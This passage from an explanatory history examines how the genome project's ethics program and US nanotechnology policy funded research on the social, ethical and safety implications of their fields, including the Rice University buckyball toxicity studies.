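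Under the recommendations, published in a medical journal in 1995, researchers who wanted to reuse stored samples would have to get new consent from the donors or obtain a waiver. Many scientists objected that this would take time and money, and that it treated genetic information as more dangerous than other medical facts. According to Boyer and McEwen, the recommendations nevertheless became the basis for many of the procedures now in use. Most genome researchers today avoid the need for new consent by asking for consent to future studies when they first collect a sample.

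This is a fairly strong case at level 4. The recommendations are dated and came before the change in practice, and scientists opposed them, so it is unlikely that the field was about to change anyway. However, the directors themselves point to another cause. It became much easier to identify people from their DNA, especially after ancestry-testing companies built large databases that the police could use. A study that the program funded in the early 2000s may also have helped. It found that most sample donors are willing to have their samples reused but want to be asked.

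The speed of the change is harder to establish. In 1998, three years after the recommendations, the review board in the RP11 case saw no need to ask the donors about a much larger use of their DNA than they had been told to expect.

The same concern about identification later changed how scientists share data. Boyer and McEwen link the 1995 recommendations to NIH's stricter rules on access to stored genomic data, and Dolan and colleagues list NIH's data-sharing policies among the field's accomplishments. If they are right, the ethics program affected data sharing mainly by limiting the openness that the Bermuda Principles had encouraged.

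### The populations in the HapMap project

As the first sequence neared completion, geneticists turned to the differences between people. In 2001 they were about to start the International HapMap Project, which compared patterns of genetic variation among groups with different ancestry. Most of the scientists understood that this could encourage prejudice if people took the results to show that races were biologically distinct.

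The ethics program was unusually well prepared. It had supported work by Troy Duster and others on how mistaken ideas about genes reinforce ideas about race. It had also funded the anthropologist Morris Foster, who argued that researchers should consult a community before using its members to represent a wider population. In 2000 the program called for more studies of this kind, and the anthropologists, sociologists, historians and philosophers who won grants began to meet regularly. Some later joined an ethics group for the HapMap project.

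Boyer and McEwen credit the advisers with crucial advice on which populations to include and how to name them. The project published guidelines for labeling samples precisely, so that scientists would not treat, say, people from one town as stand-ins for a race or continent. The advisers also insisted that researchers consult each community as well as get consent from each donor. The long consultations slowed the project, which frustrated some geneticists.

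The choice of populations belongs at level 3, because it determines what a study of variation can find. The labels and consultations are mostly level 4. Together they make HapMap the best case for the program's influence on genome research itself. It helped that the advisers arrived before the project had settled its methods. The geneticists also tolerated delays for consultations that did little for the speed or quality of the sequencing, which is good evidence of the program's influence.

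But they also had a practical motive. Critics had accused an earlier plan, the Human Genome Diversity Project, of "biopiracy", or taking genetic material from communities for others' benefit. Boyer and McEwen say the consultations helped "inoculate" HapMap against similar charges. They also acknowledge that many of the project's decisions came from a mix of scientific and practical concerns. Their account does not compare the sampling plan before and after the advice. The next large project of this kind, 1000 Genomes, kept community consultation but streamlined it.

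### Cystic fibrosis screening

The ethics program has had more to do with medicine than with sequencing. In 1989, scientists found a gene linked to cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that mainly affects the lungs and digestion, and doctors began to discuss screening the general population for carriers. A carrier is healthy but can pass the disease on, so people would mostly use the result to decide about having children. That tied screening to the politics of abortion, and other NIH institutes did not fund studies of it, according to Karabin and colleagues.

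The ethics program issued a call for proposals in 1991 and supported seven studies around the country. The investigators met periodically to compare their work and avoid duplication. Their results were the basis for a 1997 NIH consensus conference on screening. Professional bodies for obstetricians and medical geneticists then used the conference's recommendations in their practice guidelines. Boyer and McEwen describe this as the first time the program's research directly informed clinical policy.

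The link is unusually easy to follow, from a call for proposals to studies, a conference and guidelines, and it places the case at level 5. The program also funded research that others had declined to fund, which resembles level 1. But these studies were its own, so it did not have to persuade genome scientists to change theirs. In 1994 it used the same method for tests that predict the risk of breast, ovarian and colon cancer. The cancer group's recommendations also influenced clinical guidelines.

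### Hemochromatosis and the embedded model

In the hemochromatosis study, ethics researchers worked inside a clinical project on terms the funder had set in advance. Hemochromatosis looked like an ideal disease for genetic screening because researchers had found the main gene in 1996 and doctors could treat the excess iron by drawing blood.

In 1997, the ethics program and the CDC held a workshop on whether to screen everyone. The panel unanimously concluded that it was too early. Its members did not know how many people with the gene variant would fall ill, and they worried about psychological effects and discrimination by employers and insurers. Their research recommendations helped shape the 1998 call for the $30 million study, so the workshop had some influence on which questions the scientists asked (level 2).

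The study enrolled 101,168 adults at five centers in the United States and Canada between 2001 and 2003, according to *Iron overload phenotypes and HFE genotypes*. The study's ethics findings were mostly reassuring. Participants generally accepted genetic testing. *Genetic screening for iron overload* reports that, a year after their clinical examination, 24 of 832 survey respondents blamed the condition for problems with insurance or employment. The researchers reached 17 of the 24 and confirmed only three cases that were possibly related to the study. They did not know how many people had looked for new insurance during that year, so the survey may have missed some of the risk.

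The medical results were less encouraging. People the study identified as having two copies of the main gene variant had symptoms no more often than people in the comparison group. *Screening for iron overload* (2009), which reviews the study's lessons, therefore advised against screening the general population.

It now looks doubtful that the embedded ethics research informed the guidelines against screening, although Karabin and colleagues credit it with doing so. Its findings, if anything, removed an objection to screening, and the study's scientists treated them as support for wider clinical use.

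The dates also cast doubt on the study's influence. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, which advises doctors on preventive care, recommended against screening in August 2006. Its main literature search had ended in February 2005, and its statement does not cite the study. The task force relied mostly on other evidence that few people with the high-risk genes become ill. It also mentioned ethical concerns and the possible loss of insurance, but the 1997 workshop had already raised both.

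If the ethics program helped to stop screening, the workshop probably deserves more credit than the embedded team. The workshop's members did not have to fit their questions to somebody else's study, and they were free to advise against screening altogether. The embedded team produced useful evidence about discrimination, but there is little sign that the evidence changed the outcome.

Whether to screen the general population for hereditary hemochromatosis is still an open question. *Hemochromatosis* (2024), a clinical review, reports that general screening is not recommended, and the CDC, in *Are We Ready for Population Screening for Hereditary Hemochromatosis?*, wanted more definitive data before supporting it. Delatycki and Allen (2024), in *Population Screening for Hereditary Haemochromatosis*, argue for screening, partly because treatment is simple and effective and blood banks can generally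 use the blood that doctors remove.

### Ethics researchers in later genomics projects

NHGRI regarded the hemochromatosis study as a model for later ones. Embedded ethics researchers worked in the Electronic Medical Records and Genomics Network from 2007 and in a consortium on clinical genome sequencing (CSER) from 2011. NHGRI also began funding centers that brought ethics scholars and geneticists together in 2004. Boyer and McEwen note that a prominent genome scientist came up with the idea for these centers, which suggests that at least some scientists wanted help from ethics scholars.

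Whole-genome sequencing can reveal risks that nobody was looking for, and CSER's members disagreed about whether doctors should report them. Some ethics researchers wanted to limit what doctors disclosed. Some clinicians thought that was overcautious, and a few claimed that doctors had a duty to report any finding that might matter medically, even to patients who did not want to know. The group eventually reached what Boyer and McEwen call a "truce", and its research led the American College of Medical Genetics to revise its recommendations.

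This counts as influence on clinical practice, at level 4 or 5. The embedded researchers also seem to have had more room to disagree than those in the hemochromatosis study, but their place in the program was not secure. The 2017 funding call for CSER's successor dropped the compulsory ethics component and asked for work on stakeholder engagement instead.

### The 2008 Act and the Myriad ruling

Supporters of the program often cite two legal results, both of which belong at level 5. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 barred US employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. Boyer and McEwen say that early work by the program's grantees on discrimination provided a foundation for the act, and Dolan and colleagues list it among the field's "concrete policy outcomes". Neither account links a particular study to a particular provision.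 The act also came 18 years after the program began, and genome scientists had their own reasons to want it.

The program's link to an earlier law is better documented. Proposals from the program's insurance task force went to Hillary Clinton's health reform group and then into a 1993 bill. The bill failed, but the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 included a related protection, which barred insurers from treating a genetic risk as a preexisting condition in someone who was not ill.

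The second result concerns a case over Myriad Genetics' patents on genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that naturally occurring DNA could not be patented. The ethics program had listed patents among its subjects from the start and had funded some early studies, but Boyer and McEwen admit that it could not influence patent policy until it found a team with enough scientific, legal and economic expertise. One of its centers, at Duke University, then took a leading part. Dolan and colleagues say that research from the field informed a report by the health secretary's advisory committee on genetics, and that this report became part of the evidence in the Myriad case.

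The program therefore contributed to the ruling indirectly, at two steps' distance. The court had other evidence and arguments, and might well have reached the same decision without the program's work. It also mattered that the research reached the advisory committee, which had the standing in policy that the ethics program lacked.

### Critics and the program directors

Some critics think the program made ethics researchers "handmaidens" of genomics, who helped scientists recruit volunteers and win public acceptance but could not challenge them. The hemochromatosis study fits this description fairly well, as does the funding pattern that Lori Andrews described. Andrews, who resigned as working group chair in 1996, claimed that all but one of the ethics projects funded in one round concerned two genes that Collins's own group was studying. She had fallen out with Collins, which is a reason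 to treat her claim with some caution.

Karabin and colleagues also describe a dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that claimed there were racial differences in IQ scores. The working group wanted to quickly publish a statement on the book's errors, but Collins and his staff delayed it, arguing that the genome project had nothing to do with race. A few years later, HapMap's scientists needed advice about race.

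Other critics, especially clinical geneticists, have complained instead that ethics researchers exaggerated the dangers of genetic information and so encouraged the fear and stigma they were meant to prevent. Some ethics scholars replied that geneticists had done more to cause that fear and stigma by overstating how much genes determine. The low number of confirmed cases in the hemochromatosis survey gives the geneticists some support, though the survey covered only one treatable disease over one year.

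The two complaints are compatible, because a program can overstate the risks of a genetic test without ever questioning whether the genome project deserves its budget. The 1997 hemochromatosis workshop came closest to saying no, but it judged a medical use of genomics, not the research program that had made that use possible.

Boyer and McEwen describe the program's history as a series of "productive tensions" in which ethics researchers propose something that slows the science, scientists object, and both sides later accept a version of it. Stored tissue, HapMap and CSER broadly follow this pattern. RP11 is an exception because the scientists faced a deadline and nobody on the ethics side had the power to make them keep to the original plan.

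The directors also offer little evidence that scientists in general came to agree with them. In 2000, the program's own advisers reported that some scientists were still "indifferent or even hostile" to its research. Olson later recalled that many of the genome project's technical experts "weren't terribly interested" in ethics, and that some of the ethicists resented having to consider technical matters at all. On the handmaiden charge, Boyer and McEwen ask whether ethics research can be truly independent when the genome institute pays for it, and leave the question open.

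## Why did nanoscience centers start to study the risks and social effects of their own field?

In 2000, the US government created the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate federal research on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometers in size. A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometers thick. At this scale, some materials are stronger, conduct electricity better or react more readily with other chemicals than the same materials in bulk.

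The initiative's leaders promised from the start to fund research on the field's social effects, though not in response to demands from scholars. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, found that people who study science and society had almost ignored nanotechnology until federal grants appeared in about 2001. Officials had the genome project's ethics program as a model, and many feared that the public would turn against nanotechnology as it had against genetically modified crops. Funding for research on toxic effects grew a few years later, after the first animal studies and a campaign by environmental groups.

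### Centers, shared facilities and funders

The initiative has no budget of its own. Each agency pays for its own nanotechnology research, and the published total is the sum of their spending. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) reports that this total rose from $270 million in 2000 to $960 million in 2004. Erik Fisher is the humanist who worked in an engineering laboratory.

The U.S. Congress put the program into law with the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The act authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, including $1.73 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest share, and $1.46 billion for the Department of Energy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the only one of the five with a mainly protective mission, was authorized about $25 million, or 0.7 percent of the total.

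Part of the money was for interdisciplinary research centers, which had to compete for grants and involve universities or national laboratories. States and companies could join as partners. NSF's Nanoscale Science and Engineering Centers brought together researchers from fields such as chemistry, physics, materials science and engineering. The act also called for a network of user facilities, where visiting researchers can use microscopes and fabrication equipment that few laboratories could afford.

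Some of the initiative's early supporters, including the chemist Richard Smalley, expected it to change science as much as society. *The larger world of nano* (Mody, 2008) reports that they hoped the new institutions would remove barriers between disciplines, bring academic work to market and train a more diverse workforce. Their stated aims did not include toxicology.

### Instruments and promises

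Sarewitz and Woodhouse call "smallness" the unifying attribute of nanoscience, whose researchers did not share a single theory or object of study. Instruments gave these researchers something more concrete in common. In the 1980s, physicists at IBM used the scanning tunneling microscope to make images of individual atoms, and in 1990 IBM scientists moved xenon atoms to spell the company's logo. The logo had no practical use, but it showed that people could place atoms where they wanted. The initiative later made control part of its definition of nanotechnology, along with size and novel properties.

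Mody warns against attributing too much of nanoscientists' shared culture to the scanning tunneling microscope. They also depended on older tools, electron microscopes and x-ray diffraction, and some rarely used a scanning tunneling microscope. The culture probably came from working with a whole set of tools for making and seeing very small structures.

The other common element was the promise of applications. The initiative's first public brochure set the goal of "unprecedented control over the material world", and NSF predicted that nanotechnology would have an economic impact of over $1 trillion by 2015. The number of scientific papers with "nano" in the title rose from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991, the year NSF started its first program for the field, and reached 23,015 in 2003. Bennett and Sarewitz attribute some of this growth to real advances and some to scientists who relabeled existing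 work to attract money.

In such a culture, a good result was a new structure or property, preferably one with a possible use. A chemist could have a successful career without asking what particles did in people's lungs. In about 2005, Maria Powell, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's nanoscience center, interviewed nanoscientists, most of them physicists and chemists. Nearly all got their information on the toxicity of nanomaterials from general news outlets such as the *New York Times* and CNN. Only one had read peer-reviewed articles on the subject, yet several were sure that concerns about risk had no scientific merit.

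Such beliefs affected laboratory practice. In a survey of 82 laboratories and manufacturers around the world, 43 percent reported that their nanomaterials posed no special risks. Those that believed there were special risks were more likely to monitor workplace air and treat nanomaterial waste separately.

### Popular fears and genetically modified crops

The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" in a 1986 book about molecular machines that could build copies of themselves. In 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that such machines could multiply out of control, and he wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about a nanotechnology disaster, became a national bestseller.

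The initiative's supporters mostly replied that self-replicating machines were impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that supporters said this more to avoid Joy's conclusion than for engineering reasons. If the machines were possible, Joy had a strong case for stopping some research, which few scientists could accept. Bennett and Sarewitz acknowledge that they are speculating about motives, and the technical objections may have been sincere.

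Officials seem to have overestimated the effect of these stories on the public. One survey found that people who knew *Prey* had more positive views of nanotechnology than other people, although they trusted the industry's business leaders somewhat less.

Genetically modified crops were a more serious precedent because they had cost US farmers and companies money. *Getting Nanotechnology Right the First Time*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the lost exports at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Six days after the president signed the nanotechnology act, Philip Bond, a senior Commerce Department official, said that "as a business proposition" the government had to identify legitimate ethical and social issues and address them quickly.

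Officials may have been wrong to conclude that people rejected the crops because they thought them toxic, and that good safety data would therefore protect nanotechnology from the same fate. Mody, a historian, calls this belief a "folk theory", the sociologist Arie Rip's term for beliefs that practitioners hold without much evidence. Historical and sociological studies of the dispute point instead to anxiety about globalization and to a distrust of institutions that had grown after the mad cow disease scare. People also thought it unfair that large companies got the benefits while consumers and the environment bore the risks. If those studies are right, toxicology was worth funding for its own sake but could not prevent a backlash by itself.

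### Advocacy groups, insurers and the first animal studies

The ETC Group, an activist organization that had campaigned against genetically modified foods, suggested in 2003 that nanomaterials could become "the next asbestos". The comparison carried financial weight because Standard & Poor's estimated that total asbestos liability could reach $200 billion. Swiss Re, which sells insurance to insurance companies, published its own study of nanotechnology's risks, *Small Matter, Many Unknowns*.

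In 2005, Environmental Defense, a less confrontational group, asked the US government to spend at least $100 million a year studying the health and environmental risks of nanomaterials, but did not ask anyone to stop work. Its supporters pointed out that the EPA had spent $40 million to $60 million a year studying the risks of airborne particles, which scientists already understood much better.

By then there was some evidence of harm. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) describes two independent studies in which researchers put carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, into the lungs of mice and rats. Both studies found toxic effects that differed from those of carbon black, an ordinary soot-like powder. This suggested that small size alone did not explain the harm.

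However, the studies were hard to generalize from. One team used three kinds of nanotube with different amounts and types of leftover metal, and the other used a soot that was 30 to 40 percent amorphous carbon, with some nickel and cobalt. Publications on the toxicity of ordinary fine particles outnumbered those on engineered nanomaterials by about 100 to 1. To learn which feature of a nanotube caused the damage, toxicologists needed chemists who could make and measure well-defined samples, so safety research gave the disciplines a practical reason to work together.

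### The ELSI precedent

Many of the initiative's supporters believed that the genome project's ethics program had headed off public concerns, for example that the project was a cover for eugenics. They wanted similar protection. The introduction to the papers from a September 2000 NSF workshop gave the purpose of social research as helping people "take advantage of this new technology sooner, better, and with greater confidence". A later chapter gave a more demanding purpose, helping policymakers make "course corrections". These two purposes conflict when a study finds a good reason to slow down.

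At a House hearing in April 2003, the political theorist Langdon Winner warned against a "nano-ethics" program that would be separate from both research and policy. He had the precedent of the genome program in mind. Fisher and Mahajan similarly concluded that social research would have no effect unless it became part of decisions on research or research policy.

### What the 2003 act required

The act went further than the genome program had. It called for a research program on ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns, and for public discussions such as citizens' panels. Every interdisciplinary nanotechnology center had to "include activities that address societal, ethical, and environmental concerns". Agencies also had to integrate research on these concerns with nanotechnology research "insofar as possible". As far as Fisher and Mahajan knew, no federal technology program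 had combined the two kinds of research in everyday technical work.

The act named one concern that sounds less strange now than it did then: the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Fisher and Mahajan thought Congress might have included it either as a sensible precaution against an unlikely disaster or as an empty gesture to calm popular fears.

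However, the act did not reserve any of the budget for social research. The House Science Committee had defeated an amendment that would have set aside at least 5 percent, the share that the law required for the genome program. The act also did not specify who should consider the social concerns, or whether anyone could change an experiment because of them. A center could apparently comply by holding public lectures, even if none of its chemists attended.

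But other parts of the act told agencies to speed up private companies' use of nanotechnology and to secure US leadership in the field. Fisher and Mahajan saw a contradiction between haste and reflection that Congress had left for the agencies to settle. The act did let outsiders check on the agencies by requiring annual spending figures and an independent review every three years. Its funding authorizations ended with fiscal 2008, but many of its other provisions have no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

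### The growth of safety research

The initiative grouped safety research, education and studies of social effects under one heading, "societal dimensions." This makes its early budgets hard to interpret and can hide how differently safety research and social research fared.

In fiscal 2004, the federal government spent $8.5 million on nanotechnology's environmental and health risks, less than 1 percent of its nanotechnology spending. It planned to spend $38.5 million in 2006 and $76.4 million in 2009. The 2009 figure was nine times the 2004 spending but still below the $100 million that Environmental Defense wanted.

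The official figures were unreliable. The government claimed that it had spent $68 million on safety research in 2006. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institution in Washington, reviewed the projects and found that this total included $55 million that should not have been counted and left out $8 million of genuine safety research. The true figure was probably about $21 million.

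Readers are likely to confuse research on nanotechnology's applications with research on its implications, because both can concern the environment. By 2006, EPA had awarded more than $22 million for applications research on how nanotechnology could protect the environment, for instance by removing pollutants from water. EPA and two other agencies funded a newer set of grants, totaling $5 million, for implications research on the possible harms of nanomaterials.

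### The two social science centers

Social research also started with little funding. Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that NSF spent about $10 million on it in the initiative's first four years, while the government as a whole spent about $2.7 billion on nanotechnology. That is less than 0.4 percent, far below the genome program's share. The grants ranged from about $30,000 to $1.7 million, for subjects as varied as the history of microscopes and methods for public debate.

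In October 2005, NSF announced two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Ethical, Legal and Other Societal Issues*, each was to work through a network of social scientists, economists and nanotechnology researchers. The political scientist David Guston led the Arizona center. Its *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2008 to September 30, 2009* (2009) lists nine collaborating universities.

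Together the two centers received over $23 million between 2005 and 2015, according to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024). This is about $2.3 million a year for both. The government's 2009 plan included $40.7 million under the societal heading, excluding safety, but that covered education and public outreach as well as social research.

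The social science centers gave researchers long-term funding and control over their own questions. They also meant that most of NSF's money for social research went to organizations separate from the ones that did the chemistry, although the Arizona center later sent people into laboratories. NSF encouraged its nanoscience centers to support social research too. Mody reports that the University of Massachusetts Amherst made it part of its center, while some others did not engage constructively. Some center directors found it hard to judge social science projects, and others reportedly worried that the work would draw attention to risks and cause the backlash it was meant to prevent.

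Safety research probably grew faster because it suited both the scientists and the agencies. A chemist can repeat a toxicity test, and a regulator can use the result. By 2007, 30 percent of leading US nanoscientists in one survey thought that nanoparticles could cause new health problems, compared with 20 percent of the public. The public worried more than the scientists about a loss of US jobs (38 percent compared with 6 percent), privacy and a new arms race. Mody found surprisingly little research on any of these three subjects, even among social scientists.

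### A European comparison

European nanoscience organizations commonly included social scientists. Mody's examples are the Dutch NanoNed consortium, the Cambridge Nanoscience Centre and IMEC, a microelectronics laboratory in Belgium. This arrangement was closer to the "accompanying research" that the European Commission's expert group had recommended in 2004 than to the American approach, which used two separate centers.

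Robert Doubleday at Cambridge studied what people thought after taking part in public discussions of nanotechnology. They were enthusiastic about its possibilities, but as they learned more, they began to doubt that the institutions in charge would find hazards and regulate products properly. More toxicology research would not have answered that concern unless people also trusted those who funded it and acted on its results.

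Safety research in Europe also had funding problems. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering asked the government for £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years, just to develop methods and instruments for testing nanomaterials. In its first reply, the government agreed that more research was necessary but gave no plan for it. In December 2005, it published a review of the gaps in knowledge.

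The American program may have had a longer influence in Europe than in the United States. At a federal workshop in 2024, Clare Shelley-Egan of Delft University of Technology described how it had inspired the European Union's policy on "responsible research and innovation", which aims to bring social concerns into research early.

### After the centers closed

Social research lost its main support when NSF's funding for the two centers ended in 2015. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP) found no budget line for ELSI research in the initiative's 2021 budget report. About 3 percent of that year's budget was for safety research. IATP campaigns for closer regulation of nanomaterials, but its claim about the missing line is easy to check. IATP also reported that a participant at one of the initiative's own planning workshops said ELSI research had gone unfunded for some time.

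The subject survived mainly as part of safety planning. In March 2010, participants in a federal workshop asked for ELSI topics to become part of the next safety research strategy, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Risk Management Methods & Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*. The strategy's 2024 update contains a separate ELSI review, the National Law Review reports. Including ELSI in a strategy costs much less than a research center, but it does not fund the research.

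In July 2024, the initiative's coordination office invited ten social scientists to Washington to rebuild its links with their field. The office wanted to attract new people, so it chose few who specialized in nanotechnology. Participants suggested that calls for proposals could require scientists to include social scientists, and that social scientists could study the initiative's own culture. By then, researchers had taken methods developed through the nanotechnology program into synthetic biology and artificial intelligence.

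The initiative now puts safety and ELSI together under "responsible development". The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026), published in April, lists $53.9 million for this category in fiscal 2024, or 2.4 percent of the total, and an estimated $49.1 million in 2025. It has no separate figure for social research. All but one of its examples of progress concern safety, and the exception is a project on how the public and other interested groups view nanotechnology and genetic engineering in food.

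Even the safety research has partly moved away from the materials that nanoscientists make. Toxicologists now use methods they developed for carbon nanotubes to study wildfire smoke, fumes from 3D printers and tiny plastic fragments in human tissue. These studies are useful for understanding pollution but are less likely to change what a nanoscience laboratory makes.

The president's request for fiscal 2026 would cut funding for responsible development to $15.5 million, 68 percent below the 2025 estimate. NSF's part would fall from $13.5 million to $3.2 million, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies risks to workers, would get no nanotechnology funding. The initiative's total funding would fall by 32 percent. Congress does not have to follow such requests, and it did not follow the one for the genome institute that year.

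Funding for shared instruments would be cut less, by 15 percent. NSF funded its network of user facilities through 2025 and has invited proposals for a successor that will also serve quantum research. In 2025, the National Academies reviewed the initiative and recommended that Congress renew it as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure". All six of the review's key recommendations concern facilities and the people who use them.

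## How did one nanoscience center make safety a problem for chemists?

The Center for Biological and Environmental Nanotechnology opened at Rice University in Houston in 2001 with money from NSF. Its founders promised applications, such as membranes to clean polluted water and gold particles to treat cancer. By 2004 its director, Vicki Colvin, was measuring how much of a nanomaterial it takes to kill human cells. Colvin was a materials chemist with no graduate training in biology.

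An anthropologist followed the center's scientists from 2003 to 2008 and interviewed the main people in the disputes over this work. The center's grant helped pay for the fieldwork, and participants could review the account before publication. The account may therefore favor the center, though it includes much that the center's leaders must have disliked.

### Two meanings of "implications"

People around the center used the word "implications" in two senses. Toxicologists and environmental engineers meant the risks nanomaterials posed to people and nature. Many nanotechnologists meant the risks to nanotechnology itself, including research on toxicity, because the field could lose its funding if the public became afraid of it.

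Colvin and Mark Wiesner, an environmental engineer who had helped set up the center, argued in public for studying toxicity. Wiesner often brought up DDT, Freon and asbestos. Colvin and her colleague Kristen Kulinowski gave a talk called "Wow to Yuck?", about how enthusiasm for a new technology can turn to disgust. By 2003, the three had given versions of it more than two dozen times.

Many colleagues wanted them to stop. Some tried to keep them from being invited to meetings, and others raised the matter with senior administrators at Rice. Colvin's doctoral adviser took her aside to ask whether she realized what she was doing. At NSF, even the manager of her own grant opposed her, and her critics there said the agency did not pay for toxicology.

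The critics had a reasonable point about the division of labor, since companies and regulators normally test a product before it goes on sale. Colvin answered that if nanomaterials were as new as their makers claimed, toxicity data on the same substances in bulk could not show that they were safe, and that if those data were good enough, nanotechnology was not very new.

Neither side had much evidence. When Colvin reviewed the subject in October 2003, she had to rely mostly on studies of ultrafine particles, such as those in diesel exhaust. Critics said it was wrong to speculate about risks without data, and Colvin replied that claims of safety were just as speculative. Late that year she turned her own laboratory to the subject. She later said that she had largely written an EPA call for proposals that brought in other research groups.

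This is level 2 on the scale of influence, because a leading chemist changed the questions she asked. Colvin did so after two years of arguing with environmental engineers, activists and hostile colleagues, and no ethics or safety unit made her do it. She also described herself as someone who reacts strongly to being told not to do something. Other institutes could hardly plan for a chemist with that experience and temperament.

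Wiesner moved more slowly. He thought toxicology was too treacherous to learn on the side, so he worked with established toxicologists, first in Marseille and later in Los Angeles.

### The International Council on Nanotechnology

The center also created the International Council on Nanotechnology (ICON), which brought together companies, officials, academics and civil society groups. Companies paid most of its costs, and NSF provided a supplementary grant. ICON eventually brought arguments about public opinion into the center's laboratories, though at first it had looked like a way to keep them out. For example, a member from Intel proposed looking for "hot spots", the stages of a material's life when people are most likely to come into contact with it. This proposal shifted some of the research toward workers who make and handle nanomaterials.

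ICON and the center launched an online database of research on the benefits and risks of nanomaterials, which *The Engineer* called the first in the world. ICON also paid researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review how the industry protected its workers. According to *ICON Report Finds Nanotech Policies Lacking* (2006), the review concluded that companies needed to document their safety practices better and share them. ICON's funders can't have welcomed this conclusion, so its publication is some evidence that they did not control the results.

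### The fish experiment

The center's best-known experiments concerned the buckyball, or C60, a hollow molecule of 60 carbon atoms shaped like a soccer ball. Richard Smalley and others had discovered it at Rice in 1985, and the discovery had won a Nobel Prize, so any bad news about buckyballs was also bad for Rice.

Colvin first approached Günter Oberdörster, a leading authority on the toxicity of ultrafine particles in mammals. He suggested his daughter Eva, an environmental toxicologist at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. Colvin sent a graduate student, Christie Sayes, to her with about five liters of buckyballs in water.

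C60 hardly dissolves in water, so the Rice chemists had dissolved it in a solvent called tetrahydrofuran (THF), added water and evaporated the solvent, which left clusters of buckyballs 30 to 100 nanometers across. Eva Oberdörster kept nine young largemouth bass for 48 hours in water with 0.5 parts per million of these clusters, and nine others in clean water. The exposed fish had about 17 times as much oxidative damage to the fats in their brains.

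The study was small and had some odd results. The gills and liver showed no such increase in damage, and four smaller fish given twice the dose did not show a clearly larger effect. Oberdörster also had no control tank with water put through the same solvent treatment without buckyballs, so she could not rule out that something left over from the solvent had caused the damage.

Semiconductor Digest's *Environmental journal publishes controversial buckyball study* (2004) reports that the study became a hot topic at a national nanotechnology conference in Washington, where some people accused the media of misleading the public. Oberdörster also complained about the coverage. She thought the benefits of nanotechnology made it "a great trade-off", but said that "scary stuff like 'the buckyballs will eat your brains' sells much better."

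### Why Colvin withdrew

Colvin's name is not on the fish paper, and the two women disagree about the reason.

Oberdörster said that when she ran out of buckyballs and asked for more, Colvin refused because she disliked the experiments' results. According to Oberdörster, Colvin had not expected any toxicity, did not want the results to get out, and feared for her career, which was built on these particles. Oberdörster thought the data were solid and wanted to publish them so that others could try to repeat the experiment.

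Colvin agreed that she had asked for her name to come off the paper, but said it had too little data to be convincing and was bound to be controversial. She objected that the study used uncoated buckyballs, which companies did not generally sell. She also admitted worrying that a public role in the dispute might cost her the directorship of the center.

Colvin and Oberdörster were recalling events from three or four years earlier, and they had been rivals. By early 2004 Colvin had started her own experiments on cells, again with Sayes. Her group and Oberdörster's submitted papers to *Science* at about the same time, and the journal accepted neither. Oberdörster then published first and appeared in the *New York Times*. Some people, including fellow scientists, confused the two women, so Colvin was linked to a study she had tried to leave.

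One statement from the time supports part of Colvin's account. On March 29, 2004, before the paper appeared, Semiconductor Digest's *Fish exposed to buckyballs develop brain damage* (2004) quoted an email from Kevin Ausman, the center's executive director, saying it was not clear whether the buckyballs or a contaminant had caused the damage. So the center already had a scientific objection, and it turned out to be a good one. This does not contradict Oberdörster, because someone who fears that a result could hurt her career can also have good reasons to doubt it.

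### From "is it toxic?" to "which version is toxic?"

For Colvin's own study, Sayes and her colleagues exposed two types of human cell to four versions of the buckyball. One was plain C60 in clusters, and the other three had different chemical groups attached to their surfaces. For each version, the team looked for the concentration that killed half of the cells within 48 hours.

The university's press release, *Rice finds 'on-off switch' for buckyball toxicity* (2004), gives that concentration as about 20 parts per billion for the plain clusters and more than 5 million parts per billion for buckyballs with the most hydroxyl groups (each an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom). The more the chemists had modified the surface, the less toxic the buckyballs generally were. The team proposed that plain buckyballs produce reactive forms of oxygen, which break open the cell membrane.

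The release describes the difference as more than ten million-fold, but the two concentrations it reports show only that it was at least 250,000-fold. Even that would be an enormous effect for a change that, as Colvin pointed out, chemists make every day.

Oberdörster had asked whether C60 was toxic. Colvin thought this question was too simple because chemists can attach many groups to a buckyball, so "C60" covers a large family of materials. Testing every member would take too long and would not explain anything. She asked which versions were toxic and what feature of the surface made them so. If chemists could answer that, they might be able to predict the toxicity of untested versions.

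The new question also let chemists treat toxicity as a property they could adjust. Colvin said that the technique "allows us to dial the level of toxicity up or down". A chemist could leave the particles' surface bare to kill cancer cells or bacteria, or cover it if the particles might end up in a river.

### Why chemists gave credit for it

Materials chemists build their reputations by showing how a material's structure produces a useful property. Paul Alivisatos, Colvin's doctoral adviser, did this with tiny crystals that emit light, and Smalley spent much of his later career on the uses of carbon nanotubes. Colvin presented toxicity as another property that depends on structure. Most of her colleagues thought that toxicologists only wanted to know whether the rat had died. She could show them a relation between surface chemistry and cell death, a kind of result they knew how to judge and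 build on.

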